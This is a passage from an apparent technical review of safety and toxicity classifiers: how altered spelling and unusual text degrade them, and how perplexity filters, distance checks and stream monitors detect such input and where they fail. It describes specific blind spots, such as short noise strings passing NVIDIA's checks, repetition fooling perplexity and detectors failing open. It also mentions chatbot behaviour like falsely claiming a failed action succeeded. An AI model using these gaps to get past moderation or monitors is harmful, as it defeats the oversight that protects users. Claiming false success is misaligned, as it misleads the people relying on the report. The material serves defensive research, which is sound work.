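If robustness to one alteration transfers poorly to others, developers have to update a classifier whenever people invent a new one. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, built a system for making these updates. They altered English comments in nine ways. Six change characters, by inserting, repeating, swapping, removing, masking or replacing them with look-alikes. The other three abbreviate phrases, add text that sounds authoritative or add distracting words. Each kind has 2,584 training texts and 1,294 test texts. They report results as accuracy, which does not separate missed harm from false alarms.

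The team first trained a BERT classifier on one kind of alteration at a time and tested it on the other eight. Accuracy fell on almost all of them, and on many the classifier did no better than guessing. The "invalid" class in the word-salad study had the same weakness when its training examples contained only one kind of damage.

Training on the nine kinds of alteration one after another makes the classifier lose some accuracy on the earlier ones. ContiGuard tries to prevent this by storing a few examples of each earlier alteration and keeping the classifier's internal vectors for them close to what they were before the update. It also weakens internal features that push towards both verdicts, since these do little to separate toxic from harmless text.

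In addition, a language model writes notes on what each altered comment probably means and whether it contains signs of toxicity. The system turns the comment into a vector $x$ and the notes into a vector $a$, and blends them:

$$f = \frac{x + w\,a}{1 + w}$$

The system computes the weight $w$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the difference between the two vectors. At $w = 0.5$, the comment contributes two thirds of the result and the notes one third. The notes never contribute more than half, which limits the damage if the language model misreads the comment.

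| Method | Accuracy after all nine alterations |
|---|---|
| Train on each alteration in turn | 78.3% |
| Train on all the data together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |

ContiGuard slightly outperforms a classifier trained on all the data together, but the comparison is unfair because only ContiGuard had notes from a language model. Without the notes, it does almost 4 points worse than that classifier. A developer who can keep all the training data may do just as well by retraining on everything. ContiGuard's advantage is that updates are quick. With a fifth of the training data, it learned one new alteration in about nine minutes.

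Kang, Miao and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate, a collection of altered texts that people wrote. It did better there than on its own artificial test, and it beat the best detector from the original NoisyHate study, which had scored 67.2. The version without a language model also did well and processed about 220 texts per second. This suggests that training on artificial noise can help with human-written noise, although people probably use many of the same nine alterations.

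ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate when it trained on 20% to 60% of the artificially altered text than when it trained on all of it. The team attributes this to the artificial alterations being more extreme than those people use. A developer who tests only on artificial noise could therefore keep adding training data after it has stopped helping with real messages.

### More harm caught, more false alarms

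*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020), an older study, shows the drawbacks in more detail. The researchers altered words associated with toxicity by scrambling letters, inserting look-alikes or substituting similarly spelt words. They trained BERT classifiers with and without these changes on a dataset of Wikipedia comments and another of tweets. To check that the altered comments were still recognisably toxic, they had ten people rate original and altered versions, and found no significant difference between the two.

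| Training texts | Test texts | Recall, Wikipedia | F1, Wikipedia | Recall, tweets | F1, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.914 | 0.685 | 0.721 | 0.730 |
| Unaltered | Altered | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.313 | 0.446 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.697 | 0.588 | 0.529 | 0.618 |
| Altered, with repeated phrases | Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.653 | 0.739 | 0.685 |

On the Wikipedia comments, training on altered text raised recall but lowered F1, so precision must have fallen. For every 1,000 toxic comments, the classifier caught 697 instead of 608, but its false alarms rose from about 420 to about 675, almost three more for each additional toxic comment caught. On the tweets, recall rose by 22 points and precision fell only from about 0.78 to 0.74, which most operators would consider worthwhile.

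As the last row shows, F1 on unaltered text fell by 0.032 for the Wikipedia comments and 0.045 for the tweets. This version of the classifier also trained on comments with harmless phrases repeated at the end, so the altered characters may not account for the whole drop.

Kurita and colleagues also tried to repair the text inside the model. They trained a network called a denoising autoencoder on sentences in which a program had altered 70% of the words. The network had to predict the original words from the altered words' letters and the surrounding sentence. Context matters because "duck" may be a bird or a disguised swear word. A toxicity classifier then used the network's internal vectors as part of its input.

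When the classifier's own training data contained no altered text, this method caught 64.2% of the toxic Wikipedia comments with altered characters, compared with 60.8% for BERT. F1 rose from 0.600 to 0.610, so the gain was small but did not come from flagging comments indiscriminately. The autoencoder still required the kinds of alteration to be known in advance. BERT performed better on repeated phrases, so the team averaged the two models' predictions. After training on both kinds of noise, the average reached a recall of 0.799 and an F1 of 0.628 on Wikipedia comments containing both, compared with 0.765 and 0.614 for BERT alone.

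*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) found even larger differences between datasets after training BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on three unaltered texts for every altered one. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, accuracy on unaltered text fell by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, accuracy on unaltered text changed by at most half a point, while accuracy on altered text rose by 45 points for BERT and 59 for RoBERTa.

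The paper's explanation is that the Jigsaw classifiers relied on a few internal components, while the ToxiGen classifiers relied on many. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot assume that the loss in performance measured on one dataset will be the same on another. A developer needs to test the classifier on unaltered text from the service where it will run, and on altered text, both harmful and harmless.

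### Looking up examples instead of retraining

Retraining also takes time, usually days or weeks, but a service may need to respond to a new alteration the same day. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier from Meta that looks up labelled examples when it judges a text. It turns the text into a vector, finds the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones in a library, and gives all four to a language model with the text. An operator can add examples to the library within minutes or hours.

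The team measured performance with AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), the 0-to-1 measure from OpenAI's early tests. The table shows results on I2P++, a set of image requests and captions that differ from the classifier's training data. The team first used the original library, then added 1,691 examples from I2P++ and a similar collection.

| Alteration | Original library | With added examples |
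|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| All capitals | 0.311 | 0.843 |
| Typos | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.249 | 0.601 |
| Similar-looking characters | 0.165 | 0.549 |
| Inserted punctuation | 0.183 | 0.318 |

The added examples more than tripled the score on unaltered text but helped much less when punctuation broke up the words. The language model can apparently read such text, because inserted punctuation did not lower the score on requests like those in its training data. The lookup is a more likely cause of the smaller gain, since the search may return unrelated examples if the punctuation changes a text's vector enough. All the added examples were unaltered, so adding altered copies to the library might help, but the team did not test this.

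The library also seems better suited to correcting missed harm than false alarms. When Chen and colleagues swapped all its labels and removed the explanations, the classifier changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.5% of the harmless requests it had judged correctly, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.3% of the harmful ones. They attribute the difference to the underlying language model's safety training. Adding a harmful example may therefore quickly help the classifier catch a new disguise, but adding harmless code or misspelt messages may do little to stop it from flagging such text.

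## Can a system notice that a text is beyond its classifier?

Cleaning the input and retraining the classifier help only with the kinds of unusual text that developers expect. A system can also try to recognise other texts that the classifier is likely to misjudge and handle them differently. Simple checks are good at detecting strings of random characters, but they also flag harmless code and text in less common languages. Even a perfect test for unusual text would miss the classifier's errors on ordinary text, and it would flag some unusual texts that the classifier labels correctly.

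### Low confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the classifier's own confidence, but it can mislead. A network can assign near-total confidence to text unlike its training data, and in the word-salad study a confidence threshold caught only 35.8% of the scrambled sentiment texts. Confidence is more useful for detecting ordinary prose on an unfamiliar subject.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares two signals that a text is unusual, low confidence and high perplexity. High perplexity means that a language model predicts the text poorly. Each percentage in the two signal columns is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen new text as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

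| Familiar text | New text | Low confidence | High perplexity | Change in classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | 78.9% | 60.2% | – |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | 88.8% | 75.4% | – |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 57.5% | 98.7% | +0.6 points |
| Sentence pairs for inference | Pairs from another source | 78.7% | 94.6% | −22.6 points |

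Confidence was better for detecting new categories, and perplexity was better for detecting a new style or source. In moderation, low confidence should therefore be more useful for detecting a new topic, and perplexity for detecting an unfamiliar format.

Perplexity picked out the business reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier labelled them slightly more accurately than the film reviews, so sending them all to a human reviewer would have gained almost nothing. The same signal would have been a useful warning for the sentence pairs from another source.

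### Perplexity

A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of "The library closes at nine" probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. The sentence's perplexity is about 14, the same as if each token were one of 14 equally likely options. If every token of a noise string has a probability of 0.0001, its perplexity is 10,000.

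Perplexity averaged over a whole text can hide a short burst of noise. A message with 90 tokens at a perplexity of 14 and ten at 10,000 has an overall perplexity of only 27. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested two filters, one for the whole text and one for windows of ten tokens. Both caught at least 99% of harmful requests that contained unreadable machine-generated strings. But averaged over five language models, the whole-text filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary requests, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% across the models.

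Neither filter detects harm itself. Jain and colleagues set the thresholds at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings and poorly on readable attacks. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have naturally high perplexity, according to the same paper.

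How surprising a text looks to a language model depends on the model's training data. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a tool that screens requests to chatbots, describes perplexity checks that use a version of GPT-2 and warns of "significantly more false positives" on non-English text and code. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, gives the likely reason for other languages, which is that GPT-2 is heavily English-centric, so its probability estimates for them are weaker and less stable. A newer model trained on more languages and more code should produce fewer false positives. But a harmless key or password would still look surprising if it was randomly generated, because no model can predict it.

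Repetition causes the opposite error. After a few exclamation marks in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to another, so a message of 200 exclamation marks has low perplexity and passes the check. The comparison of confidence and perplexity also found that repetition easily fools language models.

One of the two checks NVIDIA offers measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of any text longer than 20 words and flags values above 1,845.65. It caught 49 of 50 machine-generated attack strings and flagged 0.04% of harmless texts. However, the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 strings, so the check was certain to catch 49 of them.

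The other check divides a text's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. It caught 31% of attacks and flagged 7.44% of harmless texts. Long, predictable texts score highest, so the check cannot catch noise. For example, a noise string of length 500 and perplexity 10,000 scores 0.05. A noise string of 20 words or fewer would pass both checks.

### Distance from the training examples

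A system can also measure how far a text's internal vector lies from those of the training examples. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the training vectors vary in each direction. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes it separately for safe and unsafe examples:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the text's vector, $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the training vectors. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the text as out-of-distribution. Suppose a vector lies 3 units from the average. If training vectors typically vary by 3 units in that direction, its distance is an unremarkable 1, but if they typically vary by only 0.5, its distance is 6.

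This correction makes a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. A random toxic text was further from the safe average than a random safe one 94% of the time with the Mahalanobis distance and 73% of the time with ordinary distance.

Their full system combines several measures of how close a text is to safe examples, using vectors from three models. It learns from about 40,000 safe English texts and no offensive ones, and flags whatever differs from them. When it caught 95% of the offensive texts in one benchmark, it flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

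The comparison is easier than it looks, because the safe texts always came from Ganguly and colleagues' own collection of requests to chatbots, while the harmful ones came from other datasets. A system that recognised the source would do well without recognising harm, as Fomin's detectors did. Similarly, the reported 99.6% on code shows that the system can tell harmful texts about code from ordinary safe requests, but not that it avoids flagging harmless code.

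In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guards on data that excluded seven kinds of harmful or deceptive chatbot behaviour, such as claiming that a failed action had succeeded. The guards caught an average of 39% of conversations containing these behaviours. Adding checks based on perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45%, a larger gain than using a guard with 20 times as many parameters.

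The thresholds in that test limit false alarms only on harmless conversations like those in the training data. The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless texts that trigger alarms to the training data, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. This suits code or a new language better than it suits random strings, which have no common pattern to learn.

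For altered text, vector distance could be a better guide than perplexity. If a large model has recognised a misspelt word, the text's vector may lie close to that of the original, and the classifier can probably classify it correctly. The choice of layer may also matter. *AdaptiveGuard* uses the second-to-last layer, but Chiang and Lee's results suggest that the difference between familiar and foreign text may already have faded by then.

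### Watching the stream of scores

A service can also look for changes across many messages. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor built on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which compares two sets of numbers. The monitor stores an initial set of scores as a fixed reference and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200. For every possible score $x$, it calculates the share of recent scores at or below $x$, written $F_{\text{recent}}(x)$, and the same share for the reference. The statistic is the largest gap:

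$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the gap at 0.1 is 0.30. To choose the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless messages, recorded the largest gap in each, and took the 97th percentile of those gaps.

The main experiment had 800 runs, 20 for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes. Each stream had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 different ones. The monitor correctly detected the change in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100, the alarm came after an average of 39.7 messages.

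A detection counted as correct only if the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on a matching stream without the change. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

Most of the new messages were harmful requests, including paraphrased requests, requests in Singlish and requests with unreadable machine-generated strings attached. None of the five changes introduced noise strings without a harmful request, so the monitor may have reacted mainly to the larger share of harmful requests. One change came closer to separating format from harm. It placed harmful passages inside long texts, but the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300. The monitor still raised alarms, after an average of 25 to 47 messages depending on the classifier.

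A monitor that tracks a classifier's scores can't detect noise that gets the same low scores as harmless prose, because the distribution of scores does not change. In a separate test with 22 harmful texts, most of which the classifier scored as almost certainly safe, the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Leong also tested a monitor that compares the texts' internal vectors instead of their scores. It detected all 120 changes, with false alarm rates of 0% to 10%. It might also detect noise that gets ordinary scores, but Leong did not test this.

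The monitor also misses unusual text when it is rare. If 1% of messages change, the underlying gap cannot exceed 0.01, but the alarm threshold in one of the study's set-ups was 0.29. In a simulation, about 20% of messages had to change before the monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of streams. A method that adds up small deviations over time required only 4% to change, and detected the shift after about 930 messages. But its false alarm rate on mixed traffic rose to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

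Mixed traffic also caused problems for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong replaced the uniform harmless requests with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The test used one classifier, and only 74 of its 3,768 requests were code. It also left out harmless requests that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so real traffic could produce more false alarms.

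### When the classifier's input changes

Some classifiers, such as LionGuard 2, classify text using vectors from a larger language model. If the provider updates that model, the same message can produce a different vector, and the classifier may misclassify text it used to classify correctly.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on vectors representing online comments, then added random noise to the vectors of the test comments. The chance that the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from at least 85% to 50%, and its accuracy fell to 51.7%. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

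Noise can reverse a classifier's verdict without lowering its confidence. If a toxic comment's weighted sum is +2, the classifier gives it a 0.88 probability of being toxic. Noise that subtracts 4 from the sum lowers that probability to 0.12, which makes the classifier 88% confident in the wrong label.

The simulated change was larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. Their formula adds noise to each of the vector's 896 numbers. At the level where performance first fell to 50%, the noise vector is about 0.84 times as long as the original vector. With noise about a third as large, performance hardly fell. The study shows what a large change could do, but because it did not compare vectors from two real model versions, we can't tell from it how often updates cause such a change.

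The full distribution of confidence can show more than its average. Two-class confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so its average can fall by 0.12 only if the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is at least 0.24. A gap of 0.24 would trigger the alarm in one of Leong's set-ups, where the threshold is 0.19, but not in another, where it is 0.29. An alarm would not show whether accuracy had fallen, so an operator also needs to run labelled messages through the classifier after each update.

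### Predicting the guard's errors

A more direct approach is to train a separate model to predict when a guard is wrong. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) train a model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct, given the text and the verdict. The model does not need the guard's scores or internal vectors. To test it on unfamiliar text, they used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text, holding out each in turn.

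The three guards were right on 58% to 69% of texts, averaged over the datasets. A predictor that assumes a guard is always right has the same accuracy, so a useful error predictor has to do better. GPT-5.4, with ten labelled examples in its instructions, was 84% accurate at judging whether Granite Guardian was right, compared with 58% for that assumption. For the two stronger guards, its best results were 79% and 83%, compared with 68% and 69%. For Granite Guardian, it did no better than that assumption on the only dataset made up entirely of harmless requests.

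GPT-5.4 gave only yes-or-no answers. Smaller models also gave probabilities, but with calibration errors of 21% to 35%, so an operator could not take "90% likely to be correct" literally. They were better at ranking verdicts by reliability than at estimating these probabilities. If a system accepted only the most reliable verdicts and allowed 10% of those to be wrong, it could keep 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard. If it allowed 15% to be wrong, it could keep 37.5% to 52%.

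Faulkner and colleagues found these cut-offs using the correct labels of the test texts, which an operator would not have for live traffic. The datasets are also harder than normal traffic. Guards make fewer errors on normal traffic, and a system could probably accept more of their verdicts there. None of the 13 datasets consists of noise strings or altered spelling.

### What to do after an alarm

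When a check flags a text, the system can ignore the classifier's verdict. It then has to send the text to another classifier or a person, or block it.

Leong tested conformal prediction, a formal method for deciding when to abstain. It uses labelled examples to set a cut-off so that the correct label's probability is at or above it about 90% of the time. For a new text, the system keeps every label whose probability reaches the cut-off and abstains unless exactly one remains. For example, with a cut-off of 0.2, the system keeps both labels and abstains if the probability of "harmful" is 0.5, but keeps only "harmful" if it is 0.95.

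The 90% holds only if new texts resemble the labelled examples. For one classifier, the method kept the correct label for 91% of harmless requests but only 39.5% of the paraphrased harmful requests that replaced them. Giving more weight to labelled examples that resembled the new texts raised the 39.5% to 78.5%, but it added at most 1.5 percentage points for the other three classifiers. The test was severe, because all the labelled examples were harmless and all the new texts were harmful.

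Human review can be expensive. The table applies the reported rates to a million messages a day, assuming that nearly all are harmless. If a review takes 30 seconds, one person can check 840 messages in a seven-hour shift.

| Check | Share sent to review | Messages a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, perplexity of beginning and end | 0.04% | 400 | 1 |
| Jain and colleagues, perplexity of whole text | 6.3% | 63,000 | 75 |
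| NVIDIA, length divided by perplexity | 7.44% | 74,400 | 89 |
| Jain and colleagues, perplexity in windows | 8.9% | 89,000 | 106 |
| CorrectGuard, 15% of accepted verdicts wrong | 48–62.5% | 480,000–625,000 | 570–740 |
| CorrectGuard, 10% of accepted verdicts wrong | 64–76% | 639,000–762,000 | 760–910 |

The perplexity rates come from ordinary requests and would be higher on a service whose users send a lot of code.

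A second classifier is usually more practical. The reasoning guard that Na timed took about ten seconds per verdict, so nine copies running all day, each checking one message at a time, could check 74,400 messages. A system like Gemini's, which uses a stronger model only when the first score is middling, could also use it when perplexity or distance is high. It would then catch strange texts with extreme scores. But the second model may repeat the error if it can't handle that kind of text either.

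If a system blocks every text it flags as unusual, each false alarm rejects a harmless message, and many of those messages would come from programmers and people who write in less common languages. Jain and colleagues call dropping one in ten harmless requests untenable and recommend sending high-perplexity texts to other checks instead.

An alarm from a stream monitor needs a different response, because it does not identify any particular message. An operator can label a sample of recent messages to find out whether the classifier is making more errors, then retrain it or reset the monitor. Leong advises against automatic enforcement based on such an alarm.

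### When there is no score

A second classifier may also return nothing if its token limit is too low. Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and operators often limit the total number of tokens to save money. Leong asked three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 requests. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit. With 500 tokens, they returned valid scores for 99 or 100 requests and separated the harmful from the harmless perfectly.

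A token limit that works for ordinary messages can fail on strange ones. Half of o3's answers to simple, harmless requests were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but it took 117 tokens to reach the same share for harmful requests with machine-generated strings attached. This comparison does not show whether the harm, the length or the strange text made the difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten harmful requests even with at least 200 tokens, so a higher limit does not always help.

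Leong's own software initially read an empty answer as 1.0, the highest risk, so several models appeared to rate every request as dangerous. Software that reads an empty answer as "safe" would allow every request that got one. NVIDIA's tool also allows the request when its detector is unreachable or returns an error, and it logs the failure without reporting an error to the calling program. An operator should instead record a missing score as a failed check, try again or use another classifier, and count how often scores are missing.
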